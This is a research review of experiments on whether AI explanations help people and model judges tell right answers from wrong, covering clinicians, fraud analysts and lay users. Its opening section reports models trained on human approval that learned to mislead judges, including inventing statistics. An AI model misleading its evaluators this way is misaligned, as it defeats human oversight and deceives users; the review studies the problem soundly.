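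Wen and colleagues trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. They trained one version with judgements of similar arguments and another with the general preferences of chatbot users. In the other, the model wrote programs. There were too few human judgements of programs to train on, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, which resembled the checks people made in a pilot study.

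Then 35 people judged the answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each question. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs and had ten minutes for each. They could run the programs and write their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output was produced before or after the training.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
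|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, preferences of chatbot users | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the training, people approved more outputs, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. If correctness had stayed the same, the first two columns would imply that, out of every 100 programs, people accepted about 14 more wrong ones and no more right ones. With the version trained on judgements of similar arguments, they accepted about 11 more wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones. They misjudged that version's answers more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

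The last column covers only cases where the model was wrong both before and after training. Each question about a passage had only two possible answers, so the model must have given the same wrong answer both times. Only its argument had changed, and people accepted the answer about 24 points more often after training. The comparison is therefore nearly as direct as one where researchers write the two arguments themselves.

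Before training, the model's arguments often had obvious flaws, such as switching from one answer to the other or citing invented evidence unrelated to the question. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and the person judging it cited them as a reason to agree. Its programs became harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. People put in at least as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on the passages and spending slightly longer on the programs.

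Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for being correct. Those models improved at the tasks and, when wrong, misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from rewarding apparent correctness, not from this kind of training itself.

The models were far smaller than today's chatbots, and the judges had little time, so the size of the effect could be very different elsewhere. The result for programs also relies on an imitation of human approval and only ten judges. Still, the results show that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate, even when nobody has told it to mislead. In terms of the advisers example, this training raised the share of wrong answers with convincing reasons.

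### Language models as readers

Researchers have begun to use language models in place of human readers because models cost less and can judge thousands of explanations. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,730 judgements, all made by language models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 explained a program's forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, then read the explanations and did five tasks. Explanations produced in the same way had earlier scored well over 4 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence.

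| What the model reader had to do | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same, in the placebo experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast would change with different inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error of a new forecast after five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise an ordinary forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
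| Recognise a forecast from distorted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the gains was statistically significant, though the estimates are too rough to rule out modest ones. In the placebo experiment, some judgements came with an explanation written for a different week, and accuracy on those was 45.8 per cent. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.95 with the real one (p = 0.002) and 3.90 with the wrong week's (p = 0.051). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that having text to read raised confidence regardless of its content. But the increases were small, and in the first task the increase from adding an explanation was not significant.

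For the last row, the researchers altered the recent consumption figures so that they no longer fitted the season. The explanations described the resulting forecasts as if nothing were wrong, and readers caught only half as many of these forecasts with explanations as without. But explanations also made them slightly less likely to reject ordinary forecasts. Their ability to tell good forecasts from bad was about the same in both conditions (d′ was about 1.1), so the explanations had made them more willing to accept forecasts in general.

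A much larger study, *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern. It introduced a test called *JUPE*, in which 14 models that can process images judged whether an answer to a question about a picture was correct. The pictures included medical scans and charts. Each answer appeared alone or with an explanation, which was a plain justification, step-by-step reasoning or a deliberately persuasive argument.

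| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.7% | 57.6% |
| Plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 88.3% | 71.4% |
| Persuasive argument | 87.4% | 70.1% |

Explanations made the models accept more right answers and more wrong ones, with no clear change in average d′. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points, from 58.3 per cent, because slightly more than half of the answers were wrong. If 90 per cent of the answers had been right and the acceptance rates had stayed the same, a plain justification would have raised accuracy from 73 to 82 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, however, rejected more of the wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

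Persuasive arguments worked no better than plain justifications. Cai and colleagues used 41 persuasion techniques and found no correlation between how rhetorical an argument was and how many wrong answers it got the models to accept. Threats had about the same effect as dense information. Marusich and colleagues had similarly found that neutral prose raised people's reliance at least as much as persuasive prose did.

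Knowing the answer did not always stop the models from accepting a wrong one either. On their own, they answered 93 per cent of a set of easy questions correctly. They rejected 84 per cent of wrong answers presented without an explanation, but only 77 per cent of those presented with a persuasive one.

The placebo results of these two studies seem to conflict. In the study by Cai and colleagues, models accepted answers slightly less often when given generic text, and much less often when given an explanation taken from a different question. The results probably differ because an explanation of the wrong picture is obviously out of place, while an explanation of one week's electricity use reads much like an explanation of another's. Cai and colleagues also measured acceptance, while Lukassen and colleagues found their placebo effect in confidence.

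In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) compared people and models more directly by showing both the same arguments. They took 100 everyday questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and picked a right and a wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote one argument for each answer and one against it. People and 17 models rated how plausible the answers were, from 1 to 5. The table shows how an argument in favour changed the average ratings for questions about social situations and for questions of general common sense.

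| Readers | Right answers, social | Right answers, general | Wrong answers, social | Wrong answers, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.26 | −0.44 | +0.47 | +0.45 |
| OpenAI models | +0.26 | +0.25 | +0.88 | +1.03 |
| Other models | +0.42 | +0.31 | +0.82 | +0.92 |

Arguments for a wrong answer raised both people's and models' ratings of how plausible it was, and arguments against an answer lowered both. Arguments for a right answer raised the models' ratings but lowered people's. Palta and colleagues suggest that people don't expect others to argue for the obvious, so an argument that a bedroom is a plausible place to listen to the radio makes them wonder whether it really is. But the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different people, so some of the drop in people's ratings could reflect differences between the two groups.

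Lukassen and colleagues say their results are analogous to human behaviour and call for tests with people. They guess that explanations would mislead people even more than models. But in Palta and colleagues' study, arguments for wrong answers changed the models' ratings about twice as much as people's. A developer could reasonably use model readers to choose which explanations to test, but would then need human participants to find out whether an explanation helps people, and by how much. Results for model readers also matter directly when a model is the judge, as is now often the case when developers train and evaluate other models.

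## Studies of professionals

Most participants in the experiments so far knew little about the subject they were judging. A doctor or a fraud analyst can check an explanation against years of training and practice. If plausible explanations mislead readers mainly because readers can't check them, professionals should gain more from good explanations and lose less from bad ones.

### Noticing that a model is wrong

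In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They judged two patients without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw image explanations of the predictions.

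| Help | Accuracy | Change from no help (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with explanation | 77.4% | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanation | 63.9% | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, about four times as much as the standard model raised it. Explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 of those points, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have recovered more than half of the loss or none of it.

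The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the AI's explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians knew enough medicine to object to such implausible explanations, which should have been useful warnings.

One possible reason they didn't is that a highlight shows which area of an image influenced a model's output, but not which feature in that area did. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) calls this the interpretability gap. A doctor who finds a relevant feature in the highlighted area will assume that the model used it. On a chest X-ray, a patch of colour over the ribs also covers part of the lungs, so a doctor looking for pneumonia could easily think the model had used signs in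 the lungs when it hadn't.

Physicians also did badly with wrong advice in an experiment led by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and published in 2024. The 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. The advice was right on six and wrong on two. The researchers randomly assigned physicians to see one of two kinds of explanation, either a box around the area that supposedly led to the advice or a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison.

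When the advice was right, physicians made the correct diagnosis 92.8 per cent of the time with boxes and 85.3 per cent with example X-rays. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6 per cent of the time with boxes and 26.1 per cent with example X-rays, a difference that chance could easily produce. Three quarters of the advice was right, and overall accuracy was about 5 points higher with boxes. No group saw advice without an explanation, so we can't tell whether either kind of explanation was better than none.

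The boxes may have helped by showing physicians where to look. On one X-ray with an easily missed rib fracture, physicians given correct advice found the fracture 64 per cent of the time with a box and 46 per cent with an example. The researchers instead favour "reliance without verification" as the explanation, because physicians agreed with the advice faster when they saw boxes. Boxes could also have made checking quicker, but physicians agreed faster with boxes even when the advice was wrong, which supports the researchers' explanation.

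*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations improved accuracy, but its participants saw only correct advice. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people follow it more often will improve their accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped participants judge the advice or only made them more likely to follow it.

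### Confidence and trust

Doctors can become more confident without becoming much more accurate. Chanda and colleagues built a system that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles and explains its diagnoses in dermatologists' terms. It lists features such as "black dots or globules in the periphery of the lesion" and outlines them on the image. The explanations did well on the overlap measure of plausibility. The features the system listed overlapped with a clinician's choices about as much as two clinicians' choices overlapped with each other (0.27 and 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1).

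The 116 clinicians diagnosed images first alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and then with the diagnosis and explanation. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, rose from 66.2 to 72.3 per cent with the diagnosis and to 73.2 per cent with the explanation. The last increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). Agreement with the system's wrong diagnoses rose from 63 to 68 per cent, though this could also be due to chance.

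Chanda and colleagues report that explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses by 12 per cent and their trust in the system by 18 per cent. But the average scores rose by only about 3.5 per cent each, from about 7.5 to 7.8 for confidence and from 6.7 to 7.0 for trust. The larger figures probably come from averaging the percentage change for each image, which exaggerates increases. A score that goes from 2 to 4 rises by 100 per cent, but one that goes from 4 to 2 falls by only 50 per cent. The increases in confidence and trust were statistically significant, but they contrast less with the small gain in accuracy when measured by the average scores.

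A follow-up did find a gain in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images each. Balanced accuracy was 79.9 per cent with the system's diagnosis alone and 82.7 per cent when the explanation was added (p = 0.013). The effect size was 0.29, compared with Haag's pooled estimate of 0.09, though the two figures may not be strictly comparable because this study compared each dermatologist's two scores and not separate groups. The researchers suggest several reasons for the better result. The system was more accurate than before, the dermatologists no longer had to rate their confidence and trust, and they saw only the explanation that the system was most confident about, whereas in the first study they saw every feature it had detected, including doubtful ones.

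In both studies, though, everyone saw the explanations last, on images they had already diagnosed. A second look or more practice with the system could have raised accuracy even without the explanations. Jin and colleagues' study of 35 neurosurgeons grading brain scans has the same problem. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, the neurosurgeons were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with the system's grade and 88.5 per cent after also seeing a heat map. The final gain was not significant. A fairer design would have half of the doctors take the second look without explanations.

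In the Johns Hopkins study, by contrast, physicians' accuracy differed between boxes and example X-rays, but their confidence and their ratings of the advice's usefulness did not differ significantly. A hospital that chose between the two by asking its doctors would have had little reason to prefer the boxes.

### How much expertise helps

Comparisons between more and less expert doctors give mixed results. In the first melanoma study, clinicians more involved in dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a magnifying device, gained slightly more from explanations (a correlation of 0.2). Accuracy fell most among those who rarely used dermoscopy. The follow-up found no relation between experience and the benefit from explanations, but it measured experience in years, and a dermatologist can practise for decades without using dermoscopy often.

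Radiologists in the Johns Hopkins experiment judged the advice better than physicians from other specialties did. On a scale from −4 to 4, radiologists rated right advice 1.23 points more useful than wrong advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.39 points higher. When the advice was right, boxes helped radiologists if the system reported low confidence and helped the other physicians if it reported high confidence. The researchers suggest that a system reporting high confidence easily sways non-specialists, and that specialists are especially sceptical when a system reports low confidence and offers only an example X-ray.

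In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, a team led by Orson Xu that included Tschandl, Daneshjou and Ghassemi tested lay people and physicians with explanations from a language model. The 623 lay people decided whether a skin mark was melanoma or a mole, and the 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin diseases. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, while others also saw similar images, a heat map or a written explanation.

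*When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) reports that when the AI was right, written explanations improved lay people's accuracy by 13.4 per cent, more than the prediction alone did. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 per cent with explanations and 14.6 per cent with the prediction alone. Physicians resisted wrong explanations better, but explanations didn't improve their accuracy more than predictions alone did. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 per cent with written explanations and 25.8 per cent with predictions alone, a difference that was not statistically significant.

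The explanations did help physicians in one way, by making their confidence better match their accuracy. A doctor who knows when she is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist, and a diagnostic accuracy score would not measure that advantage.

Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* concludes that the explanations are much less persuasive to people with clinical training, though they still have some effect. Training is a likely cause, but the two groups also did different tasks. According to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lay people chose between two options, while physicians had the harder task of proposing possible diagnoses. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to give both groups the same images and question.

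HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that people often found vague or generic rationales more convincing, so how convincing a rationale seemed was again a poor guide to its quality. People also relied on the AI more when they saw explanations before forming their own opinion.

The best evidence that written explanations can help physicians comes from radiology. In a vignette study, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several formats for a model's output. Physicians who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 per cent more accurate than those who saw the output without an explanation (p = 0.040) and 9.7 per cent more accurate than those who saw a differential diagnosis, which lists the conditions that could account for the findings (p = 0.004). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians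 find and correct the model's errors.

Radiologists may have benefited because they could compare each step with the kind of image they read every day, whereas primary care physicians see far fewer skin diseases than dermatologists do. That would fit Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help people who can use them to check an answer. But the studies used different models, tasks and formats, and a p-value of 0.040 is modest evidence when researchers test several formats. The result needs replication, preferably in a study that reports accuracy separately for right and wrong advice.

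### Accuracy and the cost of errors

Two studies of the same fraud analysts reached different conclusions about explanations. In *How Can I Choose an Explainer?*, Jesus and colleagues (2021) asked three professionals to approve or decline online purchases, half of which were fraudulent. The analysts were more accurate with feature attributions than with a model's risk score alone, but less accurate than with the purchase details alone.

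Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, brought back the three analysts and made the task more like their job. Only 15 per cent of the purchases were fraudulent, as in the cases they normally reviewed, and they could pass a doubtful one to a senior colleague. The researchers also replaced accuracy as the main measure with the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions:

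revenue lost = (0.8 × honest orders declined + 3 × frauds approved) ÷ (4 × all honest orders)

Each term is in dollars. Declining an honest $100 order counts as an $80 loss, because half of these customers don't try again and some never return. Approving a fraudulent $100 order counts as a $300 loss, which includes the lost goods, fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. The 4 in the denominator includes an honest customer's expected future purchases.

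Each row of the table covers 500 purchases. TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME are feature attribution methods, and the last two rows are placebos.

| Shown to the analysts | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and risk score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51 |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67 |
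| Score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 66 |
| Score and LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 58 |
| Score and random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| Score and irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62 |

Accuracy is a misleading measure here. An analyst who approved every purchase would catch no fraud but would still be 85 per cent accurate, higher than any result in the table. If honest and fraudulent purchases had the same average value, approving them all would lose about 13 per cent of the possible revenue, more than any loss in the table. LIME produced both the highest accuracy and the largest loss, though neither differed significantly from the result with the score alone.

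The risk score is the clearest example of how a conclusion can depend on the measure used. The score raised analysts' accuracy by nearly 6 points, mostly because they declined fewer legitimate orders. They caught about the same share of frauds as before, so the revenue lost hardly changed.

The choice of measure can't be the only reason the two studies disagree about explanations, because Amarasinghe and colleagues found no significant benefit on ordinary accuracy either. They had also changed the share of frauds, the options and the number of purchases, any of which could have mattered. With only about 75 frauds in each row, their results are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect on the share of frauds caught. They found that TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed analysts by about 15 seconds per decision.

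Even so, the analysts said they were sure of their decisions over 10 percentage points more often with explanations than with the score alone. They were less confident with the placebos and rated the information much lower, so they could tell real explanations from fake ones, but their decisions were about as good with either. The order of the experiment complicates this comparison, because the analysts saw TreeSHAP first and the placebos last, by which time they may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations.

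The type of error also mattered when people screened proposals for new ventures. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on 48 proposals. The proposals came from a global health competition run by MIT Solve, a social innovation programme. An earlier version of the paper, Lane's *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), describes the evaluators as 72 experts and 156 community screeners. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

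The 2025 paper found that AI recommendations improved screening both with and without rationales, and that adding rationales brought no further improvement. A newer version, quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), concludes that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales, although people followed them more when rationales were included.

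Evaluators were particularly likely to follow a recommendation to reject when it came with a rationale. Wright reports that this substantially increased false negatives, meaning proposals that evaluators rejected but an expert panel would have advanced. False positives fell, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the technology consultancy Okoone. Neither account gives the two error rates, so it is unclear how many good proposals evaluators rejected for each weak one they screened out. False negatives are probably the worse error in early screening, because a later round can remove a weak proposal but nobody reviews a rejected one again.

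Okoone also reports that evaluators agreed with the AI roughly 75 per cent of the time, both with and without rationales, compared with 54 per cent for evaluators who worked alone. If these figures are right, rationales must have changed which recommendations people followed more than how many they followed. A study that measured only overall reliance could have missed this effect.

"Correct" in this experiment means that an evaluator agreed with a panel of four experts. Nobody knows yet which ventures will succeed. If the panel undervalued an unusual idea, an evaluator who rejected it would still count as correct.

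### Real cases and real consequences

None of the medical decisions affected a patient. Jabbour's and Spitzer's teams used vignettes. The other studies used X-rays, brain scans and skin images from real patients, but the doctors judged them for research. The fraud analysts reviewed real purchases from 2019, so their decisions came too late to save or lose the merchant any money. The screening experiment came closest to ordinary work because its evaluators judged real submissions to a competition.

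Real consequences could change the results in either direction. A doctor responsible for a patient might check an explanation more carefully, or might be too busy to check it at all. The Johns Hopkins team lists time pressure and concern for patients among the conditions its website could not reproduce.

The mix of cases was often unrealistic too. In the second melanoma study, half of each dermatologist's images showed melanoma, whereas most skin marks they see in practice are harmless. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to melanomas and moles, although a missed melanoma can be fatal and an unnecessary removal usually leaves only a scar. The melanoma studies didn't include an equivalent of the merchant's lost revenue, so a gain of 2.8 points could benefit patients more or less than it seems.

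Professionals also find out at work how some of their decisions turned out. In interviews after the experiment, the fraud analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that they normally learn from this feedback, and that not getting it was an important difference between the experiment and their job.

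## Experiments in which explanations improved decisions

In some experiments, explanations made people more accurate, or at least less likely to accept wrong advice. An explanation can do this by exposing a system's errors or by persuading people to follow a system that is usually right, but persuasion stops helping when the system is often wrong.

### Explanations that are easy to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of being right. A person can do the task herself, check the system's answer, or accept it unchecked. If checking the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, the explanation gives her no new reason to check. If the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check, checking becomes the most attractive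 option. On this account, overreliance is a choice people make when checking takes too much effort, and researchers should be able to reduce it by making checking easier or increasing the benefit of being right.

They tested this with mazes, which are also Fok and Weld's main example of a checkable task. People had to find the right exit out of four. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, some also saw the path drawn on the maze, and others got written directions ("left, up, right, up"). Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The mazes measured 10 by 10 squares (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard).

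The table shows how much more often people accepted wrong suggestions in the first condition listed than in the second. The estimates appear to be in log odds, so a difference of 0.7 means the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about twice as high.

| Comparison | Mazes | Difference in overreliance (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation, drawn path | Easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
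| No explanation, drawn path | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| No explanation, drawn path | Hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Written directions, drawn path | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Written directions, drawn path | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Reward of 1 cent, reward of 50 cents | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

In the hard mazes, the drawn path clearly reduced overreliance, and it did so again in a later experiment with 114 other people. Written directions contained the same information but didn't help, presumably because following them took about as much work as solving the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

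In an exploratory analysis, the drawn path also made people more accurate in the hard mazes. Lower overreliance doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, because a person who rejects one exit still has to choose among the other three.

The evidence that difficulty matters is weaker. The interval for the easy mazes is so wide that it includes the estimate for the hard ones, and Vasconcelos and colleagues did not test whether the path helped more in hard mazes than in easy ones. They had also begun two studies with reading questions, in which the system highlighted its answer in either one paragraph or five, but stopped both early because the effects did not seem large. They think the longer text wasn't much harder, since many people said they had skimmed it for key words. That may be right, but it is easy to explain a disappointing result afterwards by saying that the task was too easy or the explanation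 too hard to check.

A small exploratory experiment made the errors even more obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 participants each received three wrong suggestions, 45 in total, and accepted none of them. This shows that people will reject advice they know to be wrong, which is reassuring but not very surprising. But a system that can detect when its path crosses a wall doesn't need a person to notice, because its developers could have it discard the path and look for another one.

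Even the ordinary drawn path was an unusually good explanation, because it crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong and never when it was right. In the advisers example, this would be like giving convincing reasons for every right answer and visibly faulty ones for every wrong answer. Few real explanations separate right from wrong answers so cleanly. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take much less work to check than doing the task, and suggests they build some.

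Showing people pictures of similar cases may improve their decisions. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making* (2022), 328 visitors to an Austrian art festival walked through an artificial indoor forest and decided whether mushrooms were edible or poisonous. A tablet app classified photographs of the mushrooms, and visitors who also saw explanations made better decisions than those who saw only the classifications. A related online experiment with 410 people, *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, varied both the explanations and whether people received an educational intervention. In *Of Deadly Skullcaps and Amethyst Deceivers* (2023), Hinterreiter, Humer and colleagues look back on three mushroom studies and conclude that visual explanations can bring people's trust in a system closer to what is warranted, and so improve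 their decisions.

*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* compared three kinds of explanation in an experiment with 501 people. Examples of the most similar mushrooms improved decisions more than heat maps or visual concepts taken from inside the system. People can compare a mushroom with the examples without knowing how the app works. In the experiment on the fat content of meals, the same kind of comparison helped people catch errors.

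Similar examples aren't always the best explanation, though. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, physicians who received correct advice did better when it was explained with boxes than with example X-rays.

### Arguments for and against an answer

Most explanations give only the case for the system's answer, although readers may need the case against it more. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* reports an experiment on this with 125 people who had finished high school. Each person judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, to problems from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Participants knew some mathematics, physics and chemistry but usually couldn't solve the problems themselves. They earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

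One group saw only the answers. Other groups also saw the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The table's last column gives discrimination (d′), calculated from the two acceptance rates.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 0.16 |
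| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 0.39 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 0.57 |

The researchers' figures don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones and that traces merely persuaded them. Compared with people who saw no explanation, people with full traces accepted many more right answers and almost exactly the same number of wrong ones. Their accuracy and discrimination were about as good as those of people who read both sides. People with summaries also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people with no explanation. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

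People who read both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, but the 7-point reduction could easily be due to chance. With 25 people in each group, each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so the difference between any two groups has a margin of error of about 14 points.

Two-sided explanations would also lose their advantage with a more accurate system. If 90 per cent of the answers had been right and the acceptance rates had stayed the same, people would have been 66 per cent accurate with arguments on both sides, 71 per cent with an argument for the answer and 72 per cent with the full trace. Arguments against right answers make people reject some of them, and this matters more when most answers are right. The developer of a system that recommends medicines, for example, might still prefer two-sided explanations if they worry mainly about people accepting wrong answers.

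A related idea is to give people evidence on both sides and leave out the system's recommendation. Tim Miller proposed this in 2023 under the name Evaluative AI, because a recommendation tends to end people's search for alternatives. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested part of the proposal on 375 people in Germany. Each participant read 20 facts, such as age, education and health, about four individuals and estimated the probability that each earned more than the median income.

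The experiment measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 for an income above the median, 0 for one below). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The model behind the evidence scored 0.178.

| Help | Average Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
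| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only, shown at once | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence only, behind two buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

The last group was closest to Miller's proposal, since people could choose when to look at the evidence for and against. It had the worst average score, although scores did not differ significantly across the five groups (p = 0.154 after correction for multiple tests). Each person made only four estimates, so the scores were also noisy. Every group that received evidence took longer than the group with only a recommendation, and none had a better average score.

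In an earlier experiment that Kornowicz describes, Le and colleagues (2024) had people sort houses into three price bands. Evidence without a recommendation improved their decisions without slowing them down. Le and colleagues showed some of the evidence by default, used six facts per house instead of 20, and gave each person 12 houses. Any of these differences could explain why the two experiments' results conflict. Of the 91 people in Kornowicz's experiment who had buttons to open the evidence, 34 did not open it every time, so some of them made estimates with little or no help.

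The evidence may also have been hard to use. It showed, in a bar chart and in words, how much each fact raised or lowered the model's estimate. But people probably already know that a university degree makes a high income more likely and part-time work makes it less likely. They need help weighing these facts against each other, which a recommendation provides, and Evaluative AI removes the recommendation.

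### Choosing when to show an explanation

If explanations make people accept more advice, they should help most when people accept too little. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, built a system that shows different explanations depending on how much the user trusts it. They tested it on lay people answering school science questions and on doctors diagnosing patients from a list of symptoms.

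Each person worked through 30 problems. They first answered alone, then saw the system's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10, and these ratings predicted their behaviour on the next problem. When doctors disagreed with the system, they switched to a wrong diagnosis 26 per cent of the time if their trust was high and 8 per cent if it was lower. If their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent otherwise.

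When trust was 4 or lower, the system added an explanation that supported its answer, and accuracy rose by 10 to 19 per cent, depending on the task. In another experiment, when trust was above 8, the system gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong, and accuracy rose by 8 to 20 per cent. People benefited less when the system showed either kind of explanation on every problem, and doctors became less accurate when it always showed supporting ones. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always saw supporting explanations came across many misleading ones and lost trust in them.

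These large gains apply only to problems where the person's first answer differed from the system's and their trust was low or high, so the gain over all 30 problems must be much smaller. The comparison is also less fair than a simple randomised one. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, but the explanations could affect how people's trust developed during the experiment. People with low trust in one group may therefore have differed from people with low trust in the other.

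Most of these tests used a simulated system. In another, 60 people answered the science questions with help from a real language model, Llama 3.1. On the same kind of problems, their accuracy was 58.4 per cent without explanations and 67.8 per cent when the model adapted its explanations to how much they trusted it. People also seem to have become better at telling good advice from bad. They accepted right advice more often than wrong advice by 16.5 percentage points without explanations and by 31.8 points with adapted ones.

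The explanations may not have caused all of the improvement. People who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer, which could have made them think harder. When trust was high, a forced pause of 10 seconds reduced overreliance even when no explanation was shown.

This method would be difficult to use outside an experiment because it requires a measure of the user's trust, and few people would rate their trust after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the system's recent accuracy and other records of the interaction, but their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with the participants' ratings. The participants also learned immediately whether each answer was correct, which users seldom do outside an experiment.

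### Making people think first

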